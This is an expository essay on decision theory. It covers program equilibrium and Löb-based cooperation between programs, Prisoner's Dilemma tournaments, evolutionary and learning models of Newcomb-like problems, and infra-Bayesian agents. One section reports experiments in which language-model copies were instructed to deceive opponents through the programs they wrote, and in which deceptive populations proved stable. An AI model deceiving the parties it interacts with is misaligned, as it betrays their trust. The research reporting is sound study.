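Skalse proves that every theory has some problem in which a rival does better, but the problem differs from one theory to the next, so it does not follow that all theories are equally good. A theory that loses only when someone has computed its advice and arranged the payoffs so that following it loses may still be much better than one that loses regularly. An orthodox causalist also cannot use the theorem to excuse a particular loss, such as the one in Oesterheld and Conitzer's Adversarial Offer, since evidentialists avoid that loss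 by refusing to buy.

*The entangled dimensions of decision theory*, a forum post that maps combinations of principles, treats consistency results as relative to what we demand of an agent and which environments we expect her to face. That seems the right way to use them. Some principles conflict only when predictors are around, so someone who will never meet a predictor can keep them all, but someone who expects to meet many has to decide which one to give up. She may already have decided. Gallow's theorem, for instance, doesn't require an evidentialist to give up anything more, because she rejected the causal sure-thing principle when she took one box.

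## Programs that read each other's code

Programs are easier to predict than people, because anyone with a copy of a program's code can in principle work out what it will do. If two programs play the Prisoner's Dilemma and each receives the other's code first, each faces something like Newcomb's predictor. Logicians and game theorists have designed programs that cooperate with each other in this setting, even though the game has only one round. Whether their theorems favour a theory like FDT, as they may seem to, depends largely on whether the agent is the program or the person who submits it.

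### Lewis's prisoners

Lewis (1979) argued in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* that the Prisoners' Dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem. Their payoffs can be identical, as in the dilemma of the psychological twins. The only difference is that a prisoner's million depends on whether the other prisoner leaves his $1,000 behind, while in Newcomb's problem it depends on a prediction.

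Lewis removes this difference in stages. The prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody has to make a prediction either, if the million depends on some process whose outcome is evidence of what the chooser will do. One such process is to build a replica of the chooser, put it in the same situation and watch what it does. The replica might be a copy made atom by atom, or "a pattern of bits in a computer". But the most readily available replica is another person in the same situation, such as the other prisoner.

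Even with a poor replica, leaving the thousand can be the better choice on EDT, because the threshold is 0.5005, the same as for a predictor. Lewis applies this threshold to the average of two probabilities: that his partner takes the thousand if he takes it, and that his partner leaves it if he leaves it. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, for example, the average is 0.55, and on EDT leaving the thousand is worth $200,000 and taking it is worth $101,000.

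Lewis would take the thousand in both puzzles. His argument makes it hard to justify taking one box against a predictor while defecting against a sufficiently similar partner, but it gives no reason to prefer one-boxing and cooperating to two-boxing and defecting. It also weakens the complaint that Newcomb's problem is too strange to judge, since prisoner's dilemmas are, as he puts it, "deplorably common in real life".

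### Cooperating with exact copies

Oesterheld describes a simple dilemma in an interview, Filan (2026), *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*. Ann and Bob each choose whether to keep $1 (defect) or give the other $3 (cooperate). If both give, each gets $3, and if both keep, each gets $1. If only one gives, the giver gets nothing and the other gets $4.

Now suppose that Ann and Bob submit programs to choose for them, and that each program receives the other's code as input. A program equilibrium is a set of programs from which no player gains by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, introduced the term and gave this example:

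*If the other program's text is identical to mine, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If Ann and Bob both submit this program, each gets $3. If Ann submits anything else, Bob's program defects and she gets at most $1, so she has no reason to switch, and neither does Bob. Without the programs, only mutual defection is stable in this way.

Tennenholtz also proved that program equilibria can produce any payoffs available from the players' strategies, as long as each player gets at least the amount the others could hold her to, which here is $1. The programs carry out an agreed plan and punish any player whose program differs from the agreed text. For example, Ann's program might always give while Bob's gives half the time, for an average of $1.50 to Ann and $3.50 to Bob. Mutual defection is also a program equilibrium. The theorem shows that cooperation can be stable, but not that anyone should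 expect it or aim for it.

Exact matching is also fragile. Oesterheld points out that an extra space in one program is enough to make both defect. Rewording the rule in one program as "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" has the same effect. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of adding an irrelevant comment. Ann and Bob can agree on a text if they talk beforehand, but people who write their programs independently will almost never match.

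Much of the later work looks for more robust programs. Oesterheld admits that this notion of robustness is intuitive and that papers on the subject usually don't formalise it. A game theorist who came to his conference poster found this strange. By the formal definition, the equilibrium with exact copies is as good as any other.

### Cooperation by proof

If each program runs the other to see what it will do, neither ever finishes, because each runs the other running the first, and so on. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) avoids this regress with a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds one and otherwise defects.

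The proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Numbers can stand for texts, so arithmetic can express claims about programs and proofs. If the axioms prove only truths, no program can exploit FairBot by defecting while it cooperates.

When two FairBots meet, they cooperate. Each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will, so mutual defection looks as consistent as mutual cooperation, but Löb's theorem rules it out. The theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, is that if the axioms prove □*X* → *X*, where □*X* means "*X* has a proof", they also prove *X*.

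Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates" and *B* be "the second FairBot cooperates". The argument, which Vladimir Slepnev discovered, then runs as follows:

1. From the code of the two programs, □*B* → *A* and □*A* → *B*.
2. So if *A* and *B* both have proofs, both are true: (□*A* and □*B*) → (*A* and *B*).
3. Any proof of "*A* and *B*" provides a proof of each part: □(*A* and *B*) → (□*A* and □*B*).
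4. Putting these together, □(*A* and *B*) → (*A* and *B*).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "*A* and *B*".

A proof that both programs cooperate therefore exists. Each FairBot finds it and cooperates.

The surprising last step relies on a sentence that refers to itself. Critch, Dennis and Russell sketch the reasoning in words in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (2022). Let *X* be "both programs cooperate", and let *S* be a sentence equivalent to "if *S* has a proof, then *X*". Suppose *S* has a proof. Then "if *S* has a proof, then *X*" has a proof, and so does "*S* has a proof", because checking a proof is a mechanical task that can be described in arithmetic. Together these give a proof of *X*, and by step 4, if *X* has a proof, *X* is true. So if *S* has a proof, then *X*. That statement is equivalent to *S*, so this reasoning has proved *S*. Hence *S* has a proof,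 and *X* follows.

Two copies of FairBot cooperate because FairBot acts on proofs of cooperation. Critch and colleagues also consider a program that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. By the same reasoning, two copies of this program defect, even though it sounds more generous. When the researchers asked roughly 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two programs like FairBot would do, around 95% guessed that both would defect. Trained people's hunches about such programs are evidently poor. A proof can correct them, but nobody has a comparable check on hunches about which act is rational.

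FairBot is much less fragile than the program that checks for exact copies. It cooperates with versions of itself written in other programming languages, and with some versions that use different axioms.

### PrudentBot and the best program

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets $3 when it could have had $4. To fix this, Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove two things:

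- Its opponent will cooperate with it.
- Its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects.

CooperateBot fails the test because it cooperates with DefectBot, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and other PrudentBots, and no program can exploit it.

PrudentBot needs an extra axiom for its test about DefectBot, that Peano arithmetic is consistent. FairBot defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. Proving that no such proof exists requires showing that the axioms are consistent, since inconsistent axioms prove everything. Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) explains that this limit, Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, is the special case of Löb's theorem in which *X* is a contradiction.

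Some readers may think it unfair to defect against CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates. Barasz and colleagues answer with a story about a woman who has a cold and must decide whether to go out. The virus could mutate and make her seriously ill, but it almost certainly won't. Formally, she is in a prisoner's dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks she should cooperate with the virus by going out and infecting her friends. If she cared about the virus, her payoffs would change and she would no longer be in a prisoner's dilemma.

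No program, including PrudentBot, does best against every opponent. For any program *X*, someone can write an opponent that defects against *X* and cooperates with everything else. *X* gets at most $1 from this opponent, while any other program that defects against it gets $4.

That opponent reacts to *X*'s text, but Barasz and colleagues show that the problem remains even among programs that respond only to what they can prove about each other's behaviour. If two such programs ever act differently against a third, some program of the same kind cooperates with one of them and defects against the other. Their example is TrollBot, which cooperates only with programs that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot.

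They reply that a TrollBot is unlikely to arise naturally, so PrudentBot may be good enough against the opponents one should expect. That is plausible, but it makes PrudentBot's merit depend on a judgement about which opponents are likely. (Contests between submitted programs settle this by letting people enter the opponents.)

### Limited searches

A real program cannot search through infinitely many possible proofs. Critch and colleagues therefore study DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), which works like FairBot but considers only proofs of up to *k* characters. It will find nothing useful if *k* is 10, but two DupocBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. This follows from a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, given in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*. Trying every string in alphabetical order would take far too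 long, but the order doesn't affect the result, so a programmer can put the known proof of mutual cooperation first. Both programs will then finish almost at once.

Critch and colleagues left open what happens when DupocBot meets its mirror image, CupodBot ("cooperate unless proof of defection"). They conjectured that DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates. This would follow if the two programs were perfect mirror images, because they would then have to act in opposite ways, and DupocBot cannot be the one that cooperates, since nobody can exploit it. But the symmetry is imperfect because both programs use the same proof checker, which might treat "cooperate" and "defect" differently.

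In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) proved the conjecture by building a proof system in which the two acts have exactly symmetrical roles. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout any proof gives another proof of the same length. So one program's search succeeds exactly when its mirror image's search does, and the argument from symmetry works. They wrote their results in about 159,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

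A limited version of PrudentBot is a harder case. To cooperate with a copy of itself, it has to prove that the copy's search for a proof about DefectBot would fail. That proof may be longer than the search limit allows. The original PrudentBot could rely on a stronger axiom, but the limited version can only be given a higher limit, which also makes the failed search longer. Duclaux and colleagues show that two limited PrudentBots cooperate if short enough proofs of failure exist and defect otherwise. Whether such proofs exist depends on an open question in logic.

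### Simulating the opponent

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) returns to the idea of running the opponent's program and uses a little randomness to prevent the endless regress. With a small probability ε, its program cooperates immediately. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent would play against it and copies that move. If two such programs meet and ε is 0.05, the chain of simulations stops after 20 steps on average. The last program in the chain cooperates and every program before it copies that move, so both players are certain to cooperate.

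Bob cannot gain by submitting something else. Suppose his program cooperates with Ann's with probability *p*. Ann's then cooperates with probability 0.05 + 0.95*p*, and Bob gets an average of

(1 − *p*) + 3(0.05 + 0.95*p*) = 1.15 + 1.85*p*

dollars. This rises from $1.15 if he always defects to $3 if he always cooperates. Ann's program is slightly exploitable, since it cooperates with a determined defector one time in twenty.

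Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) that one can still run an opaque program, such as a large neural network, when it may be impossible to prove anything about it. They also extend simulation to more than two players. If the programs have access to the same random numbers, simulation can support every outcome that Tennenholtz's method can, but without shared randomness it can't support all of them.

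*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) presents several of these programs, including the exact-copy program, DupocBot, PrudentBot and a simulating program. Each is a cooperative equilibrium when both players submit it. Someone who accepts all the proofs must still guess which program the other player will submit.

### Choosing a program

That guess is an ordinary decision under uncertainty, and a causalist can make it in her usual way. Ann's choice of program affects what Bob's program does, because Bob's program reads what she submitted. Suppose she thinks Bob will submit FairBot with probability *f* and CooperateBot with probability *c*, and will otherwise submit DefectBot. On CDT, her options are worth:

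- FairBot: 3*f* + 3*c* + (1 − *f* − *c*)
- DefectBot: *f* + 4*c* + (1 − *f* − *c*)

FairBot is better by 2*f* − *c*, so she should submit FairBot rather than the other program if she thinks Bob is more than half as likely to submit FairBot as he is to submit CooperateBot. EDT gives the same answer unless she regards her own choice as evidence about Bob's.

Program equilibria are Nash equilibria among people who choose programs, so a causalist can accept every theorem about them. She can still defect in the original dilemma, because Lewis's prisoners cannot affect each other's acts, whereas players who swap code can. Submitting FairBot is more like taking a pill, before the predictor arrives, that makes you a one-boxer, which CDT also recommends.

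Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." Their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and may need impossibly long computations, while people read each other's minds only in a very loose sense.

### Being a program

The theorems look different if the agent is the program. Its opponent already has its code by the time it runs, so nothing it does can change what the opponent read. Once FairBot proves that the opponent will cooperate, it knows that defecting would bring $4 instead of $3. CDT and EDT therefore both recommend defecting, just as they both recommend taking both boxes when the agent can see the million.

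But a program that reasoned this way would have different code. FairBot would find no proof that it cooperates and would defect, leaving both with $1. A defender of FDT concludes that the program should choose as if it were setting its output both in its own run and in its opponent's reasoning about it. On this view, it should compare $3 for mutual cooperation with $1 for mutual defection, and cooperate. Barasz and colleagues call the dilemma with exchanged code analogous to Newcomb's problem and say that philosophical alternatives to CDT and EDT inspired their work.

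The idea of non-causal influence is older than FDT. Leslie (1991) imagines a universe with two matching halves, in which his double does whatever he does. If he wants a bird killed in the other half, he only has to throw a stone at the corresponding bird in his own. He calls this "quasi-causing" and considers it "just as good as true causation for guaranteeing that things get done". Leslie develops points from Lewis's paper, though Lewis did not think those points justified cooperating.

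The theorems support FDT only with the further principle that a running program ought to do whatever the best program to submit would do. A causalist will reject this principle for the same reason she distinguishes the right act from the best disposition. She can say that Ann was right to submit FairBot and that FairBot, if it is an agent at all, passes up a dollar.

FairBot does not follow FDT. Filan remarks that the exact-copy program does not compute expected utilities. FairBot doesn't either, and it never considers what would happen if it gave a different output. It follows a fixed rule that happens to do well, so its success is evidence for that rule rather than for any theory of how to reason.

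Some programs Critch and colleagues describe come closer, since they reason about what follows from their own acts. CIMCIC cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates", and it succeeds with copies of itself and with DupocBot. DIMCID defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". Critch and colleagues thought DIMCID would cooperate with CooperateBot, but Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large enough search, it defects against everyone.

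In formal logic, "if *P*, then *Q*" is true whenever *P* is false, so a proof that DIMCID defects is also a proof of "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", whatever the opponent is like. DIMCID defects if it finds such a proof, and by Löb's theorem one exists. When DIMCID meets DupocBot, both defect and get $1, although even CooperateBot gets $3 against DupocBot.

FDT still needs an account of what would follow if a procedure gave a different output, and DIMCID shows that the "if" of formal logic is not enough on its own to provide one. An agent that used this "if" to consider its options could decide not to cooperate because it had proved that it would not cooperate.

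## Tournaments, evolution and learning

A tournament measures how well a program scores against the other entries. In an evolutionary model, strategies that score well become more common, and in a learning experiment an agent repeats the acts that have had the best results so far. Treating these results as advice about how to choose requires the bridge principle that what wins, survives or is learned is rational.

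### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people who had studied the Prisoner's Dilemma to submit programs that would play it repeatedly. Axelrod (1980), in *Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, called his report on the contest a "primer" on how to play the game effectively. He received 14 programs and added one that chose at random. Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, with these payoffs in each round:

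- Both cooperate: 3 points each
- Both defect: 1 point each
- One defects: 5 points for the defector and 0 for the cooperator

Two programs that always cooperated would therefore score 600 each, and two that always defected would score 200 each. The winner was tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, submitted by Anatol Rapoport. It cooperates in the first round and then copies its opponent's previous move. It averaged 504 points a match, and the runner-up averaged 500.

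Axelrod published the results of the first tournament and then opened a second to the public, including readers of computer hobbyist magazines. Tit-for-tat won again, this time in a field of 63 programs whose authors did not know how long the matches would last.

In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025) got the surviving code to run on modern computers and repeated the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63% of the repetitions, and a program by Otto Borufsen, which had originally come third, won 31%. The original runner-up had a bug and came twelfth once they fixed it. Tit-for-tat's victory was therefore no fluke, though another program might well have won with different random numbers.

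The outcome did depend on which strategies entered. Programs in the second tournament cooperated 75% of the time on average, and many entrants, knowing the earlier result, had designed theirs to get along with something like tit-for-tat. When Knight and colleagues added 209 other strategies, the best of the original entries was Borufsen's, in 16th place. Machine learning had produced eleven of the fifteen strategies above it. Harper, Knight and colleagues (2017) had shown that strategies trained against more than 170 opponents could win tournaments against those same opponents, so the machine-learned strategies had in effect been trained against much of the field.

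Small errors also hurt tit-for-tat. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by accident, the other retaliates, and they go on punishing each other in turn. When each move had a 1% chance of being flipped, Borufsen's program came tenth among the original entries and tit-for-tat finished below it.

Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, applied different rules to the match scores from the first tournament. (This is Amnon Rapoport, not the Anatol Rapoport who entered tit-for-tat.) They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, with the group winners meeting in a final. Tit-for-tat won in 11% of the 756,756 possible groupings, and the original runner-up won in 30%. If programs are ranked by the number of matches they win, tit-for-tat comes last, because it can never outscore its opponent in a match. It also ties for last if only the eight programs that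 never defect first take part. In the original contest, two lower-ranked programs had largely determined the order of those eight.

The payoffs also affect which strategy wins. Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that tit-for-tat might lose if a lone defector gained 200 points, a lone cooperator lost 200, mutual cooperation gave each player 1, and mutual defection gave each −1. They also cite simulations by Tobias Kretz in which different payoffs produced different winners. All these games are prisoner's dilemmas, so anyone who holds that winning strategies are rational would have to specify which game counts.

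### Many rounds and one

Even a strategy that won every such tournament would tell us little about a one-shot dilemma. Consider three ways to play 200 rounds against tit-for-tat:

- Defect throughout: 5 + 199 × 1 = 204 points
- Cooperate throughout: 200 × 3 = 600 points
- Cooperate until the last round, then defect: 199 × 3 + 5 = 602 points

A causal decision theorist who knows that her opponent is playing tit-for-tat for 200 rounds will cooperate in the first 199, because each defection would cause a retaliation. An evidential decision theorist will do the same. The two can disagree only in the last round, for instance if the players are psychological twins. That round is a one-shot dilemma, and tit-for-tat's overall success does not help to resolve it.

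When each match has only one round, tit-for-tat has no earlier move to copy, so it cooperates. Whatever its opponent does, it scores one or two points fewer than it would by defecting.

### Open-source tournaments

In 2013 a member of the forum LessWrong organised a contest inspired partly by the work on cooperation by proof. Each entrant submitted a program in the language Scheme that received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose a move. Each program played a single round against each of the others.

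According to *Prisoner's dilemma tournament results*, the top three of the 21 entries ignored their opponents' code and acted at random. Margaret Sy's winning program, which was biased towards defecting, scored 39 points, and the next two scored 38 and 36. Simulating a random opponent produces only one of its possible moves, which may differ from the move it makes in the actual game.

Much of the ranking was due to luck. Three programs that one participant described as identical scored 24, 28 and 26. When another participant ran the contest 100 more times and averaged the scores, Sy's program fell to third place with 34.95, behind programs with 37.08 and 36.15. The second-place program in these reruns had never cooperated in the original run, so a strategy close to unconditional defection did very well against these opponents.

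That result mainly shows what people will submit to a forum contest when good programs are hard to write, and it hardly vindicates CDT. Some entrants had designed their programs to outwit sophisticated opponents but faced ones that played randomly. One entrant's program crashed whenever it simulated an opponent that used a common Scheme command. Several said they would have tested for randomness if they had expected so much of it, and if they all did so in a second contest, the random programs would do badly.

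In a 2014 follow-up, 11 programs played matches of 100 rounds. They could run their opponents' code but not read it. The lowest scorers dropped out after each stage, and the organiser ran the contest 1,000 times. In 963 runs, the same three programs reached the final and cooperated with each other to the end. In 32 other runs, a program called TatForTit won outright by defecting just before the end of its matches.

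Against one rival, TatForTit defected early enough that it lost 2 points and the rival lost 5. Defecting that early makes sense for an entrant who wants to finish first, but not for one who wants as many points as possible. A tournament with a prize therefore gives entrants a different goal from the one in the payoff table, so the winner may have played the dilemma itself badly.

### Programs written by language models

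Language models can now write the programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand such code. The models had to predict whether each of 239 strategies would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model was right 88% of the time, even with the names of the strategies removed.

Copies of one model, Kimi-K2, then wrote programs that played each other. Each pair played ten games of ten rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. After each game, both copies saw the opponent's program and could rewrite their own. Some copies had instructions only to maximise their payoff, others to do so without deception or exploitation, and others to deceive where it helped. The programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first game. Later programs relied more on the history of play and were simpler,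 mostly variants of tit-for-tat. Only 9.9% of them showed no reaction to the opponent's previous program.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested which instructions would prevail in the long run by feeding the average payoffs into a standard evolutionary model, in which a type becomes more common when it earns more than the population average. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperative and deceptive populations were both stable, so the outcome depended on the starting mix. In the Coin Game, where players move around a grid and can take coins at each other's expense, the plain payoff-maximisers took over from every starting mix.

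Someone who equates survival with rationality would have to call both honesty and deception rational in the first game and neither rational in the second. One could accept this, since good strategies differ between games. Even so, the experiment does not favour CDT or EDT, because the programs play ten rounds and can punish each other, so followers of both theories have a reason to cooperate.

### Correlated encounters

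Evolution can favour cooperation even without repetition, provided that cooperators tend to meet each other. In *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), Brian Skyrms pointed out what this means for decision theory. If individuals meet at random, everyone has the same chance of meeting a cooperator, and a strategy's average payoff uses the same probabilities whatever the strategy is. If encounters are correlated, the average payoff of strategy *A* is instead

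Σ P(partner plays *B* | one plays *A*) × payoff of *A* against *B*

A strategy's average fitness when partners' strategies are correlated has the form of expected utility in EDT, with frequencies in place of degrees of belief. Skyrms showed that if the correlation is strong enough, a strategy can spread through evolution even though it does worse than an alternative against every possible partner.

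Suppose each individual plays one round with the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0. With probability *e*, the partner is of the same type. Otherwise the partner is a random member of the population, in which a fraction *x* are cooperators. A cooperator therefore meets another cooperator with probability *e* + (1 − *e*)*x*, and a defector meets a cooperator with probability (1 − *e*)*x*. Their average payoffs are:

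- Cooperators: 3[*e* + (1 − *e*)*x*]
- Defectors: 5(1 − *e*)*x* + 1 − (1 − *e*)*x* = 1 + 4(1 − *e*)*x*

Cooperators are ahead by 3*e* − 1 − (1 − *e*)*x*. This lead is smallest when nearly everyone cooperates, because a rare defector then has many cooperators to exploit. At *x* = 1 it equals 4*e* − 2, so cooperators do better however common they are if *e* is above one half. If *e* is below one third, defectors always do better. Between these values, the population settles into a stable mixture of the two types.

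| *e* | Cooperators' average when *x* = 1/2 | Defectors' average when *x* = 1/2 | Population in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 3.0 | all defectors |
| 0.4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | one third cooperators |
| 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.8 | all cooperators |

The result also depends on the payoffs. If a lone defector earned 9 points instead of 5, *e* would have to exceed three quarters for cooperators to outscore defectors whatever their share of the population. At *e* = 0.6 the population would then settle at 40% cooperators instead of 100%.

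Skyrms's result is compatible with the version of CDT he had defended, though an evidentialist may welcome it. Any cooperator in the thriving population would have earned more by defecting against the partner she met. The formula describes which types multiply, and the individuals in the model don't have to deliberate.

The formula also doesn't depend on why individuals tend to meet others of their own type. Cooperators might recognise each other and pair up, in which case being a cooperator causes an individual to get better partners. Or they might live near relatives who share their inherited type, in which case cooperating and having a cooperative partner have a common cause. The average payoffs are the same either way, but CDT and EDT disagree about whether this difference matters, so a type's spread cannot show which theory is right about it.

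The smoking lesion illustrates the problem. If the lesion is inherited and kills some people before they have children, it will become rarer, and fewer people will smoke, even though smoking never harmed anyone. A different inherited taste for smoking, unconnected with the lesion, would not die out. Someone who inferred from the decline in smoking that people ought not to smoke would be making the mistake that critics attribute to EDT, and evidentialists who accept the tickle defence would also reject the inference.

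The result depends, too, on what selection compares. Take the population in the table with *e* = 0 and *x* = 1/2:

- Within a mixed pair, the defector beats the cooperator by 5 to 0.
- Across the whole population, defectors average 3 points and cooperators 1.5.
- Between isolated populations, one made up entirely of cooperators averages 3 points and one made up entirely of defectors averages 1.

Cooperation can spread when whole populations compete and the more productive ones replace the others, but it dies out when individuals compete within a single population. Biologists can find out which kind of competition has taken place in a given species, but it would be strange if an individual needed that information to know how to choose.

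### Similarity signals

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had language models play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma and told them how similar they were to the other player, from 0% to 100%. The design bears on the dispute because a model's choice cannot affect the other player's, so only the correlation between their choices could give it a reason to cooperate. In the paper's theory, a player who changes strategy expects the other to change with her, with a probability equal to their similarity. Mutual cooperation is then the only equilibrium of the dilemma they used when similarity exceeds 50%.

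When similarity wasn't mentioned, eight of nine models defected essentially every time. Six models always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, with full cooperation first appearing between 60% and 80%. GPT 5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in seven of its ten trials at 80% similarity, but in none at 100%. As the similarity score rose, the models' written reasoning more often included the argument that similar players would reach the same decision.

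Kundu and colleagues say they are unlikely to settle whether this way of choosing is rational, since a causal decision theorist would refuse to cooperate at any score. Their control condition supports this caution. They told some models that the score came from comparing random die rolls or coin tosses, which are no evidence about anyone's choice. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku still responded to the score. Two other models mostly ignored it but sometimes cooperated when it was 100%. Neither CDT nor EDT recommends cooperating because of a meaningless number, so a disposition acquired in training can be mistaken by both theories' standards.

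### Evolution in Newcomb's problem

Max Albert and Ronald Heiner applied an evolutionary model to the original puzzle in *An Indirect-Evolution Approach to Newcomb's Problem* (2001). In models of indirect evolution, people choose rationally given their preferences, and selection acts on the preferences, so what someone wants may differ from what helps her type spread.

Such a process can produce one-boxers. Suppose some people dislike taking both boxes so much that an extra $1,000 would not make up for it. If they follow CDT, they take only the opaque box, because they would enjoy taking both less, whatever the opaque box contained. Others care only about money and take both. Each type then grows in proportion to its winnings.

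If the predictor identifies a person's type with 99% accuracy, the first group averages $990,000 and the second $11,000, so the dislike spreads. If the predictor cannot tell the types apart, both groups find a full box equally often, so the first group earns $1,000 less on average and shrinks. In general, the dislike spreads if it raises the chance of a full box by more than 0.1 percentage points, the same threshold as in Sjölander's comparison of CDT and EDT.

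In this example, evolution can produce a population of one-boxers who all follow CDT. Counting the surviving one-boxers would therefore not show how many of them reason as evidentialists do.

### Learning from past payoffs

An individual who faces the same problem many times can adapt by learning within a lifetime. Oesterheld made a case for EDT on this basis in a 2018 paper, *Doing what has worked well in the past leads to evidential decision theory*. The argument is that an agent who tracks the payoffs of each act and repeats the better one is estimating the average payoff conditional on the act, the quantity she should maximise according to EDT.

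What she learns depends on the predictor. Suppose the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. At first she takes one box in 90% of rounds and both in the other 10%.

| | Average from one box | Average from both |
|---|---|---|
| The predictor foresees each act | $10 | $1 |
| The predictor knows only her 90% habit | $9 | $10 |

If the predictor foresees each act, she learns to take one box. If he knows only her habit, he fills the box in a random 90% of rounds, and her act in any given round gives no further evidence about what the box contains. Taking both boxes therefore looks $1 better, so she does it more often. The predictor responds by filling the box less often. She follows her own records at every step and ends up with about $1 a round.

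Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied environments of the second kind in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021). They proved that agents who learn the values of individual acts can settle only on a ratifiable policy, one that still looks best to an agent who follows it. Always taking one box is not ratifiable here, because when the box is full, taking both would pay more. In some environments these agents may never settle on any policy.

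An agent who compared whole policies would do better. With a predictor who knows her habits perfectly, taking one box with probability *p* earns an average of 10*p* + (1 − *p*) = 1 + 9*p* dollars, so always taking one box is best and earns $10. From the same experience, then, an agent who keeps a score for each act can learn to take two boxes, while an agent who keeps a score for each policy can learn to take one. Causalists and defenders of FDT already disagree about whether a chooser should evaluate acts or policies, and an engineer has to choose between them before any learning begins.

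### Learning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism is a recent attempt to design agents for environments that they cannot fully model. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by its expected payoff under the worst of them. (A buyer who judged the Adversarial Offer by her lowest expectation would reason in a similar way.)

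In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built a small working agent of this kind and tested it on Newcomb's problem with prizes of $1 and $10. It took one box whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeded 55%, which is the best policy. They say that it outperforms classical decision theories, but they report no simulation of a CDT agent and instead work out from the theory what one would do.

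The agent also had nothing to learn. Aryal and colleagues told it the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how each policy would affect the prediction, then had it choose a policy. An ordinary agent that compared policies using the same information would apparently have done just as well. They add that EDT also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason, and that their agent's reason is the correct one. The experiment can't show which reason is correct, because the winnings are the same either way.

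Their other tests use bandits, which are choices between slot-machine arms with unknown chances of paying out. In one, the first arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The probabilities may change at every step, and an opponent may set them. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulls the second arm, which guarantees an average of at least 0.4. Its regret, the shortfall from what the best arm would have earned, is at most 0.3 a round. The regret of a Bayesian agent whose prior favours the first arm can reach 0.5 a round. However, Aryal and colleagues point out that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also pull the second arm.

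In the last test, one arm pays 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent has to find out which is which. In a "risky" world, the better arm also occasionally costs 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent assigns no probability to being in a risky world. The Bayesian agents in this table always choose the arm with the highest expected payoff:

| Agent | Share of worlds that are risky | Median total regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
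|---|---|---|---|
| Infra-Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| Bayesian who expects 99% | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| Bayesian who expects 1% | 99% | 609.6 | 65% |
| Infra-Bayesian | 1% | 39.6 | 0% |
| Bayesian who expects 1% | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent does far better than a Bayesian agent that badly underestimates the danger. Where danger is rare, its median regret is about a hundred times that of a Bayesian agent with an accurate prior, although it avoids the few catastrophes. Which method looks better therefore depends on how many risky worlds the experimenters include and what prior they give the Bayesian agent. Someone choosing between the two methods would want to know how common such traps are in her own environment, and if she had a reliable estimate, she could use it as the Bayesian agent's prior.

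## Experiments with human choosers

Decades of experiments recording people's choices have established that people violate Independence, but they may just be making mistakes, as they do in long division. Experimenters can also show people that their choices violate a principle and see whether they then change the choices or reject the principle. This second method can distinguish mistakes from deliberate departures, so it more plausibly bears on how people ought to choose.

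The economist Itzhak Gilboa has turned this idea into a definition: behaviour is rational for someone if she does not wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it (quoted in Dietrich, Staras and Sugden 2020, *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*). Such experiments rest on a weaker bridge principle, that principles people endorse after informed reflection have a claim to be correct. In effect, many people in these experiments do what a philosopher seeking reflective equilibrium does alone.

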